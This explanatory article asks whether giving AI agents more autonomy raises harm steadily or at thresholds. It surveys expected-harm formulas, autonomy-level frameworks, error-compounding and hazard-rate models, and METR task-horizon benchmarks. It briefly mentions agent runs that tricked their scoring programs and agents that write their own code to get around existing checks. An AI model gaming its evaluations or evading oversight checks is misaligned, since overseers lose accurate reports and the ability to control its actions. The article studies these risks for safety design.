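# Does giving an AI agent more autonomy raise harm steadily or past thresholds?

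## What would it mean for harm to rise linearly or by thresholds?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, to take actions over a series of steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent takes an instruction, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, and it may do this hundreds of times before a person looks at the outcome. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person's involvement. More autonomy makes an agent more useful, but it also means the agent's errors can do more damage. People who build, buy or regulate agents disagree about whether harm grows a little with each increase in autonomy or barely grows until the agent passes some threshold and then rises sharply.

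If harm rises steadily with autonomy, no level of autonomy brings a sudden jump in harm, so whoever deploys the agent has to weigh each increase in autonomy against its benefit. If harm jumps at an identifiable point, it makes sense to find that point and add a safeguard before it.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent opens the ledger, finds the overdue accounts, writes a reminder to each customer, sends it and notes the date. Each action is a step, and the whole attempt, from the request to the last note, is a run. If the agent misreads a date and sends a curt reminder to someone who has already paid, it has failed at part of its task, but the harm is small and the owner can apologize. If the agent could also suspend accounts, the same mistake could cut off a good customer. Task failure and harm therefore differ, and evidence about one is often poor evidence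 about the other.

The owner can extend this agent's autonomy in three ways:

- **Length of run.** The agent may handle one week's invoices, or carry on all year.
- **Permissions.** A permission is the technical ability to read, change or send something, whether or not the owner meant the agent to use it. The agent may only read the ledger, or it may also send email, issue refunds and delete records.
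- **Checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a point at which a person or an automatic check can stop, correct or approve the agent. The owner may approve every email, skim a weekly summary, or see nothing.

An agent's capabilities, its freedom from oversight and its reliability can vary separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) contrasts an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background unwatched with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The paper uses "autonomy" for the absence of user involvement and "agency" for the capacity that tools provide. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction by scoring an agent's code for impact and for oversight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may have broad permissions and still perform badly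 on long tasks, while a very capable one may work under close supervision.

### A working formula

Expected harm is the chance of each harmful outcome multiplied by its size, summed over the outcomes. For a single run it can take this form:

expected harm = sum over steps of (chance of an error) × (chance that nobody stops it) × (loss within reach)

In symbols, H = Σ eₜ·uₜ·Lₜ, with one term for each step t of the run. Checkpoints affect u, the chance that an error gets through. Permissions affect L, the average loss from an unstopped error, which cannot exceed the value of everything the agent can change. The error rate e depends mostly on the model and the task, but it may drift during a run. Models of accumulating error describe such drift.

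In an invented example, the shop's agent takes 40 steps per run and makes errors on 1% of them. The owner misses a quarter of those errors, and each missed error does €200 of damage. Expected harm is 40 × 0.01 × 0.25 × €200, or €20 per run. Doubling only the length of the run raises it to €40. Doubling the length, the share of errors missed and the damage per missed error raises it to €160, eight times the original figure, and tripling all three raises it to €540. Harm grows this quickly without any threshold because the three increases multiply, even though each looks proportionate on its own.

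The chance that nobody stops an error is one of the factors, and it cannot exceed 100%, so the harm added by removing checkpoints depends on what share of errors they caught. If an owner who caught half of the errors stops checking, harm can at most double, but if the owner caught 99 in 100, it can rise a hundredfold.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give nearly the same formula for a single automated decision. They multiply the chance of a failure by the chance that it leads to harm at a given level of automation, and then by the average severity of the harm. In their example, a lender's system maka technical error in 3% of credit decisions, and each error that does harm costs $50,000. If 85% of the errors go through without human intervention, the expected loss is $1,275 per decision. If reviewers let only 15% through, it is $225.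 The system's error rate is the same in both cases, so an accuracy test would not show the difference in expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the practical lesson that an organisation can cut expected harm substantially, without changing the failure rate, by narrowing what the system may change and adding points of observation.

The lender's figures, like the shop's, are assumptions. The premise that automation doesn't change the failure rate is also an assumption, and Srivastava and Sah themselves doubt it. A highly automated system may get more testing than others, or it may handle so many more decisions that it encounters more unusual cases.

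More seriously, the factors tend to go wrong together. Multiplying an average error rate by an average miss rate and an average loss can give the wrong expected harm, because an agent may err most on the same day that checks work worst. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, simulated half a million customer sessions of 12 consequential steps each, with an attacker interfering in 3% of them. In an attacked session, the chance of a financially harmful action at each step rose from 0.4% to 18%, the recoverable share of the damage fell from 85% to 25%, and the agent's reach grew two and a half times. Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated average was $1,775, about 2.1 times as much. Attacked sessions made up 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The inputs are illustrative, so the 2.1 figure is not an estimate for any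 real agent, but multiplying averages should also underestimate harm wherever one cause can worsen several factors at once.

### Four shapes

Harm can rise with autonomy in a straight line, along a smooth curve, or with a true jump. It can also appear to jump when it has not. The table gives invented figures, in euros of expected harm per run, for a shop whose owner raises an AI agent's autonomy in four equal steps.

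| Notch | Straight line | Smooth curve | True jump | Apparent jump (recorded losses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 540 | 1,060 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 1,280 | 1,080 | 80 |

Harm rises in a straight line if the agent's limit for paying suppliers goes from €2,000 to €4,000, €6,000 and then €8,000, and it pays one bogus bill at the full limit in every hundred runs. Each increase adds €20 to the expected harm per run. Harm follows a smooth curve in the earlier example, where length, missed errors and reach all grow together. There is a true jump if the spending limits rise as before, but the third level also lets the agent write to the customer records and their only backup. If one run in a hundred then wipes out both, at a cost of €100,000, that single permission adds €1,000 to the expected harm of every run. Nuclear engineers call this pattern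 the cliff-edge effect, in which a small change in one parameter abruptly moves a plant into a different state.

The last column describes the same events as the first, but the shop's insurer records only losses above €5,000. The record is therefore blank for two notches, and then harm seems to appear suddenly. A similar effect may well distort the public picture of AI accidents, since, as Srivastava and Sah note, incident databases are biased towards highly visible events. A run of newsworthy disasters could follow years of smoothly growing harm that was too small for anyone to record.

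With only four readings, the smooth curve and the true jump are hard to tell apart, but measuring between the notches can distinguish them. Halfway from notch 2 to notch 3, the curve gives about €310. The jump gives either €50 or €1,050, depending on whether the agent has received write access yet, and finer measurement won't find a value between those two. Stretching or squeezing the scale of autonomy can turn a curve into a straight line, but it can't remove a jump.

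That test works well for length of run, which can be counted in steps, and tolerably for checkpoints, where one can vary the share of actions a person reviews. It works badly for permissions, which have no natural unit of size. Write access to a backup, for example, is either on or off. Permissions are therefore a plausible place to look for true jumps, but they are also where two people can look at the same figures and disagree about whether harm jumped.

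The general shape is unsettled, and Srivastava and Sah list it among their open questions. The chance that a failure becomes harm might rise with automation in a straight line, along an S-shaped curve, or at a threshold. The answer matters for their own theory, which derives a cost-minimising level of automation where the last bit of money saved equals the last bit of expected harm added. Their proof requires harm to rise smoothly and ever more steeply. If harm jumps instead, the best setting may lie just below the jump, where the two amounts are not equal. A steep enough S-curve would cause much the same problem for anyone who can only choose between coarse settings.

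### What the main positions claim

Most published arguments address whether risk rises with autonomy, and far fewer address the shape of the rise. In the best-known warning, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face argue that risks increase as people cede more control to an agent. They collected statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, sorted them under 14 values such as privacy, accuracy and safety, and judged how each value fares as autonomy increases. They found that benefits and risks both grow for some values, including efficiency, while the risks grow for safety and security.

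Mitchell and colleagues argue that actions that are safe one at a time can add up to something harmful, and that rules written in advance cover only what their writers thought of. In support, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and only human cross-checking revealed the mistake. At the first four levels of their five-level scale, they say, developers decide what code the agent can reach and can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code, and developers lose that built-in control. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit that would justify giving it up, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control.

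Most of this is a claim that harm rises with autonomy, which is consistent with either a linear rise or a threshold. The remark about code comes closest to a threshold claim, because an agent that writes its own tools may gain abilities that nobody listed and find a way around existing checks. The paper is a reasoned review and does not measure harm at any level of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues also report the opposing argument that fully autonomous systems could teach us about human intelligence, offset human error, or help with problems such as hunger and climate change.

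Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as something a developer chooses, separately from how capable the agent is. To illustrate this, they describe five ways the same model, with the same tools, could handle a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The user can be an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who signs off consequential actions, or an observer who can only watch and press an emergency off-switch.

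On this view, a powerful agent can still be supervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* says that the observer level's risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, since simple errors can compound when nobody intervenes, but that the level can suit sealed test environments and material so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse. The two camps are partly discussing different terms of the formula. Moving Feng's agent from the approver level to the observer level raises the chance that nobody stops an error but leaves the agent's tools unchanged. Moving an agent to the top level of Mitchell's scale could also increase the loss it is able to cause.

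A third position concerns the purpose of checkpoints. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It bases this on its own usage data, in which experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in fewer mandatory approvals, but its argument is sound up to a point, because oversight lowers expected harm by raising the chance that someone stops a bad action, and approving actions without thinking does little to raise it. For an irreversible action, one whose effect nobody can undo without unacceptable loss or effort, intervening "when it matters" means intervening before the agent acts.

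In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) instead proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human, to prevent human extinction or irreversible global catastrophe. Osogami argues that a few harmless actions in sequence are probably still harmless, but that nobody can be sure this holds for thousands or millions. Regulators would first exclude inherently dangerous actions, then permit sequences of a given length once there was good evidence that all sequences one action shorter carried very low risk. This procedure is safe if risk rises gradually with length, but unsafe if one more action can raise it sharply. Osogami acknowledges that length is not a direct proxy for risk, and argues only that the set of dangerous sequences grows as sequences get longer.

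### Why a scale of levels does not show a jump

Levels of autonomy are classifications, and people usually draw the boundaries between them for good reasons unrelated to measured losses, so a five-level scale is not evidence that harm rises in steps. For example, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, proposes five levels in order to settle who should pay when an agent does damage, following the British law on self-driving cars. Liability moves towards the developer as the user's control shrinks, but the cost of the damage could be the same at every level.

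A risk rating can also jump because of the rules used to assign it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adopts Feng's levels and assigns the middle two to medium risk and the observer level to high. It also scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, its reach across systems and how easily its actions can be undone. An agent with no score above 2 is rated medium risk when its user is an approver and high risk when its user is an observer, regardless of how that change affects actual losses. This may be prudent, since it prevents one alarming feature from being averaged away. An organisation can use the rating to decide when to apply stricter controls, but not to estimate how much harm those controls prevent.

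Any jumps in harm may not match the boundaries between autonomy levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes two agents at different levels, one that can earn money entirely on its own and another that first needs a single approval from its user. If the user approves, their risks are similar. The rival scales also place their boundaries differently. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs, but waits for permission before each one, would be at or near the top of Mitchell's scale and no higher than the approver level on Feng's. If harm does jump at some point, both scales could have a boundary there only by luck.

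Even the modest claim that more autonomy makes failures more severe usually rests on reasoning rather than data. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer networks, adopts the claim as a design rule because an agent that only advises mainly wastes time and misleads people when it fails, while one that acts can make unsafe changes that are slow to reverse. The survey labels the rule qualitative rather than empirical. To show a jump in harm, an experimenter would have to hold the task and tools fixed, move the agent across a boundary in small increments, and record the losses on both sides, including the small ones. None of these scales is based on such an experiment.

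## How does the chance of failure grow with the number of steps?

Researchers have borrowed mathematical models from reliability engineering, survival statistics and robotics to describe how errors build up as an agent's run gets longer. These models cover errors and failed tasks rather than damage, and they differ on whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays the same as a run goes on.

### Independent errors

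The simplest model gives every step the same small chance of error, ε, regardless of what came before. An agent gets through one step without an error with probability 1 − ε, and through n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one error in a run is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If the agent that chases a shop's unpaid invoices errs on one step in a thousand, the chance of at least one error is 9.5% after 100 steps, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. At first, the chance rises almost in proportion to the number of steps. Adding 0.1% for each of 100 steps gives 10%, close to the actual 9.5%. The increase then slows because more runs already contain an error, and further errors in those runs don't add to the share of runs with at least one.

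The expected number of errors, however, grows in a straight line. It equals nε, which gives 0.1 errors in 100 steps, 1 error in 1,000 steps and 5 errors in 5,000 steps. If every error costs the shop €50, the expected costs of these runs are €5, €50 and €250. The expected cost keeps rising at the same rate in longer runs, but someone who tracked only the share of runs containing an error might conclude that length hardly matters beyond a few thousand steps.

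Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success drops to a chosen level s. The number is ln(s)/ln(1 − ε), where ε is the chance of error at each step. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. This gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible run ten times longer, though it would barely show up on a test of single steps.

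This calculation assumes that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never corrects itself, so any error makes the task fail. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration. In their experiments, accuracy per step fell as mistakes accumulated, at least for models that answered without reasoning first.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used the same arithmetic to argue that language models are unsuited to long outputs. At an error rate of 1% per token (a word or piece of a word), a 100-token answer is right only 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that models routinely correct themselves mid-answer, and that errors cluster in a small fraction of tokens on which the rest of the answer depends.

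Clustering errors in key decisions changes the forecast only if those decisions become rarer as the work gets longer. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, 20 are key decisions with a 2% error rate and the rest are routine steps with a 0.01% error rate. The chance of a flawless run is about 61%, almost the same as with a uniform error rate of the same average. If the run doubles in length and the number of key decisions doubles too, that chance falls to 37%, as it would with a uniform rate. If the extra 1,000 steps are all routine, it falls only to 55%. The number of consequential decisions may therefore be a better measure of the length of an agent's run than the number of steps.

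### A half-life for agents

Step counts are also an awkward measure of task length because two agents may divide the same work into very different numbers of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord instead measures length by the time a person would need for the task. He uses data from METR, a research organisation that gives agents tasks whose human completion time is known and reports each agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

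Ord proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If it never changes, the chance of success halves with every additional half-life h:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the independent-error model with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of one hour, which completes 50% of one-hour tasks, completes 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

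Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. For 99% success the ratio should be about 1 to 70, so an agent with a half-life of one hour would reach that standard only on tasks shorter than a minute. Ord took the rough fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He claimed this only for METR's tasks, which are mostly in software and research engineering.

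METR plots success against task length on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step along the axis multiplies the length by the same factor. On this scale, a constant hazard produces an S-shaped curve that is nearly level for short tasks and then falls steeply. The steep fall can look like a threshold even though the risk of failure is the same in every minute.

METR (2026) warned in a January note that a time horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace, not how long it can work independently. A half-life of one hour therefore doesn't mean that an agent can safely work alone for an hour. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI.

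### A hazard that falls

People did not fit Ord's model well. In METR's data they completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put them at about 6% for tasks of 12 hours, yet they still managed more than 20%. In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard falls for agents too, by refitting the data with a Weibull curve. This curve adds a shape parameter, k, to the half-life:

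S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. If the shape is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If it is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has run without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next moment. Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Each time the elapsed time grows tenfold, the hazard halves with a shape of 0.7 and falls to less than a quarter of its previous value with the human shape.

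The table compares success rates for three workers who all have a half-life of one hour.

| Task length | Constant hazard (shape 1) | Falling hazard (shape 0.7) | Human-like hazard (shape 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 87% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 32% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 22% |

If two agents both fail half of one-hour tasks, the one with a falling hazard fails more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. The difference grows when high reliability is required. With a constant hazard, the agent completes 99% of tasks that last 52 seconds, but with a falling hazard with a shape of 0.7, it reaches 99% only on tasks of 8.5 seconds.

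Hamilton's result changed Ord's mind. In February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was convinced because every model's Weibull shape parameter was significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a Weibull curve includes the constant hazard as a special case and so can never fit worse. He also noted that the shape parameters had changed little over the years, and that newer models had improved by lowering the hazard at every point in a task.

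Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), a web version of Ord's original essay, adds that halving the hazard at all times would double the horizon at every success level, whatever the shape of the curve. This is correct for a constant hazard but understates the gain when the hazard falls over time. With a shape parameter of 0.7, halving the hazard makes every horizon about 2.7 times as long.

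The data barely favour one curve over another. Hamilton compared the Weibull with the logistic curve that METR uses, and each fitted better for seven models. In a March note, METR (2026) fitted a range of curves with some families of similar tasks left out, then used the curves to predict results on those families. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic did about equally well, and a logistic with the same steepness for every model did best. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the comparison, the choice of curve changed the estimated 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two.

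METR also showed how much a few easy tasks can affect the estimate for hard ones. When it replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks of under 15 minutes with a perfect record, the estimated 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the logistic curve could become much steeper, so it crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

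The curves disagree far more at the extremes. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. He regards horizons at that level as deeply uncertain, even though much useful work requires them. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart where failures are very rare would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's set has 228. The curves therefore give an owner almost no help in estimating how often an agent will ruin a routine job.

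### Falling hazard, or easy and hard tasks?

A deeper problem is that these curves average over tasks of different difficulty, so the hazard can appear to fall even if no run becomes safer as it goes on. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and the hazard is constant within each task. At a length of one hour, the agent completes 84% of the easy tasks and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. If the overall hazard were constant, the agent would complete 45% squared, or 20%, at two hours. It actually completes 36%, because nearly all the successes come from the easy tasks.

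Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a Weibull curve with a shape below 1 can always arise from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, and can equally arise from tasks whose hazards rise. METR therefore could not tell from such a curve, however precisely measured, whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant within a run.

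Zhao solves this by using repeated runs of the same task. Two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to the first hour's hazard twice, while one run of a two-hour task exposes it to the first hour's hazard and then the second's. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at the one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at the two-hour task. If the hazard falls over time, succeeding twice at the one-hour task should be less likely, and if it rises, more likely.

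Zhao found no model in METR's records for which two fresh starts were clearly harder than one long task. Two fresh starts were clearly easier for the five leading models in the older of two data releases, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which suggests a rising hazard. The newer release showed the same for nine of its ten leading models, but the result disappeared when Zhao separately analysed the tasks METR had timed people on and those whose length it had estimated.

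Zhao's test also assumes that repeated runs are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks does not change with length, and that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so its data cannot confirm the last assumption. The difficulty of tasks for agents may grow faster than the time they take people. Still, Hamilton's reassuring conclusion that models "get better over time" during a task is no longer supported, and whether the hazard rises or falls is an open question.

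Tests that compare agents with the independent-error formula don't settle the question either. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so independent errors would predict about 33% on tasks four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. The paper suggests that agents tend to persist in their mistakes. Yet average success across all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% the same calculation predicts, and was no lower on the longest tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a hazard that accelerates during a run, and advises operators to plan for shorter runs than independent errors would allow. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an unsolved problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

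### Errors that persist

Curves of task success treat failure as a single event, but an error can have a long afterlife. If the shop's agent records a payment under the wrong customer, it may notice at the next step, or it may base the next fifty steps on the mistake. A model with two states can represent this. After a correct step, the agent goes wrong with probability p. After a wrong step, it stays wrong with probability q. If w is the chance that the current step is wrong, the chance that the next one is wrong is

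p(1 − w) + qw

As long as errors can be corrected, so that q is below 1, this chance settles at the value where it no longer changes from one step to the next. Setting the expression equal to w and solving gives

w = p/(p + 1 − q)

Suppose a step goes wrong with probability p after a correct step and q after a wrong one. Once the share of wrong steps has settled, the number of wrong steps grows linearly with the number of steps. If q is 0.9 and p is 0.001, for example, a run of wrong steps lasts ten steps on average, and about 1% of steps are wrong in the long run. Errors are independent when q equals p, because a mistake then doesn't affect the next step.

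If errors can never be corrected, q is 1 and the share of wrong steps keeps rising. A run of T steps would have about pT errors, and each would make every later step wrong, which on average is half the run. The number of wrong steps therefore grows at first roughly as pT²/2, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples it.

With p at 0.001 and a correct start, the two-state model gives the following figures.

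| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one error | Wrong steps if errors last ten steps on average | Wrong steps if errors are never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 1.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.8 | 368 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 49 | 4,008 |

The chance of at least one error depends only on p, so it is the same whether or not the agent can recover. But an agent that can't recover takes about five times as many wrong steps as one that can over 100 steps, and about eighty times as many over 5,000. A test that recorded only whether a run had any errors would not show this difference.

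Growth falls below quadratic as runs get longer. At 1,000 steps, the formula pT²/2 gives 500 wrong steps, but the true figure is 368, because some runs have more than one error and a second error doesn't add to the count when the steps after it are already wrong. Eventually nearly every step is wrong, and each added step adds almost one more, so the line is straight again but far steeper than at the start. The line steepens gradually, with no sudden jump at any step.

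In short tests, slow recovery can look like no recovery. If q is 0.99, an error lasts 100 steps on average, and a 100-step run contains an average of 3.6 wrong steps, compared with 4.9 if errors are permanent. Over 1,000 steps, the averages are 83 with slow recovery and 368 with none. Finding out which kind of growth an agent has would require testing it on runs much longer than its errors usually last, or measuring directly how often it recovers.

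### Lessons from imitation learning

Researchers encountered the same quadratic growth long before language-model agents existed, in imitation learning, where a program learns a skill by copying an expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that such a program's errors can compound, because one mistake leads it into unfamiliar situations where it makes more. For example, a steering program that has seen only a good driver's view of the road has no example of what to do once it drifts onto the verge.

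Suppose the program errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert would meet, and that each wrong step adds a loss of at most 1. Over T steps, its total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems do produce quadratic growth. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction. Its expected number of mistakes follows the same formula as the two-state model with p = ε and q = 1 − ε, in which a mistake nearly always carries over to the next step. When ε is 0.001, the expected number is 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps, almost as many as when nothing can be corrected.

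In Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, the program acts, the expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action, and the program retrains on the old and new examples together. DAgger worked better than earlier methods in experiments that included steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. The guarantee also improves, from T²ε to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the program itself gets into and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

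If an expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows linearly. If one wrong action can spoil the rest of the run even for an expert, u may be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. The average duration of an error in the two-state model, 1/(1 − q), plays much the same role as u. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that, without further assumptions, no learning method can beat the quadratic rate in the worst case, even if it can question the expert as it learns, so feedback helps only where recovery is possible.

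DAgger's expert corrects the agent during training, so the result applies most directly to an agent that has learned to recover. A person who corrects an agent during a run might have a similar effect by lowering q, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

Some errors can't be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third state for irreversible failure. In its invented example, a run that is on track has a 3% chance per step of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. If runs can't recover, about 10% get through 100 steps without irreversible failure. If a run that has gone wrong also has a 25% chance per step of getting back on track, about 60% do.

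In this model, the hazard of irreversible failure starts at zero because a run has to go wrong before it can fail irreversibly. The hazard then rises and levels off at 3% per step without recovery, or just under 0.5% with recovery. So a hazard can rise early in a run even if the agent isn't getting worse at its work.

### From wrong steps to harm

None of these models measures the size of harm. A success curve counts a run that stops with an error message and a run that deletes the customer records as one failure each. If an agent completes its task but also emails a customer's private details to a stranger, METR's kind of scoring may count the run as a success. The two-state model treats all wrong steps alike, and the imitation-learning theorems cap the loss from each step, which rules out a single disastrous one. Wang and colleagues' model includes an irreversible state but doesn't specify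 how much harm it involves.

These models cover only the error rate in the working formula for expected harm. The same error rate can produce very different patterns of harm, depending on how losses arise. Suppose again that the shop's agent starts an error on one step in a thousand.

If each error is a separate mistaken reminder that costs €50, expected harm grows in a straight line, as before, to €250 at 5,000 steps. If instead the agent picks up a wrong exchange rate, never corrects it, and loses €50 at every step from then on, expected harm curves upward, from about €240 at 100 steps to €18,400 at 1,000 and €200,000 at 5,000. If any error would wipe out a €10,000 ledger, which can happen only once, expected harm is about €950 at 100 steps and €6,300 at 1,000, then flattens out just below €10,000. In all three cases, the agent is equally reliable at every fresh step.

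Length alone produces no threshold in any of these cases. A longer run could still cross one if it reached an action that shorter runs never reach. For instance, an agent that deletes old records at the end of the financial year poses no risk to them in a run that ends a week earlier. The jump in risk would then come from the permission to delete rather than from the extra steps.

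## What do benchmarks of long tasks show?

Most of the evidence on how success falls with task length comes from METR's timed tasks. Other researchers lengthen a task a little at a time to see where agents fail. All of these benchmarks measure whether the agent completed the task, not any damage it did.

### From human hours to a time horizon

METR's most studied set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Nguyen and Fithian describe the method, which has four steps:

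1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four attempts.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's figure.
3. An agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs that tricked the scoring program and correct their scores.
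4. METR fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50%, the left side of the equation is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

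Suppose β is 0.69, which means that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of 73 seconds or less. METR publishes 80% horizons but no 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could distort them.

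According to METR, a 50% chance at two hours falls somewhere between two extremes: every two-hour task is a coin toss, or the agent always completes half of these tasks and never completes the others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only 3% of the tasks.

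Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. Repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. So much of an agent's failure rate comes from particular tasks it can't do. This helps people who deploy agents, because they can learn which tasks to withhold. But an agent that mishandles one credit note will probably mishandle the next one too, and retrying is unlikely to help.

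Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 12 hours may take an agent far less. This is another reason not to read a horizon as how long an agent can safely run. METR also regards 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that standard, an agent that chases a shop's invoices all year is repeating a short task, and a long horizon doesn't guarantee that it will get through the year without a mistake.

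### How long are the horizons, and how certain?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress since 2024 has been faster. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks in January, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

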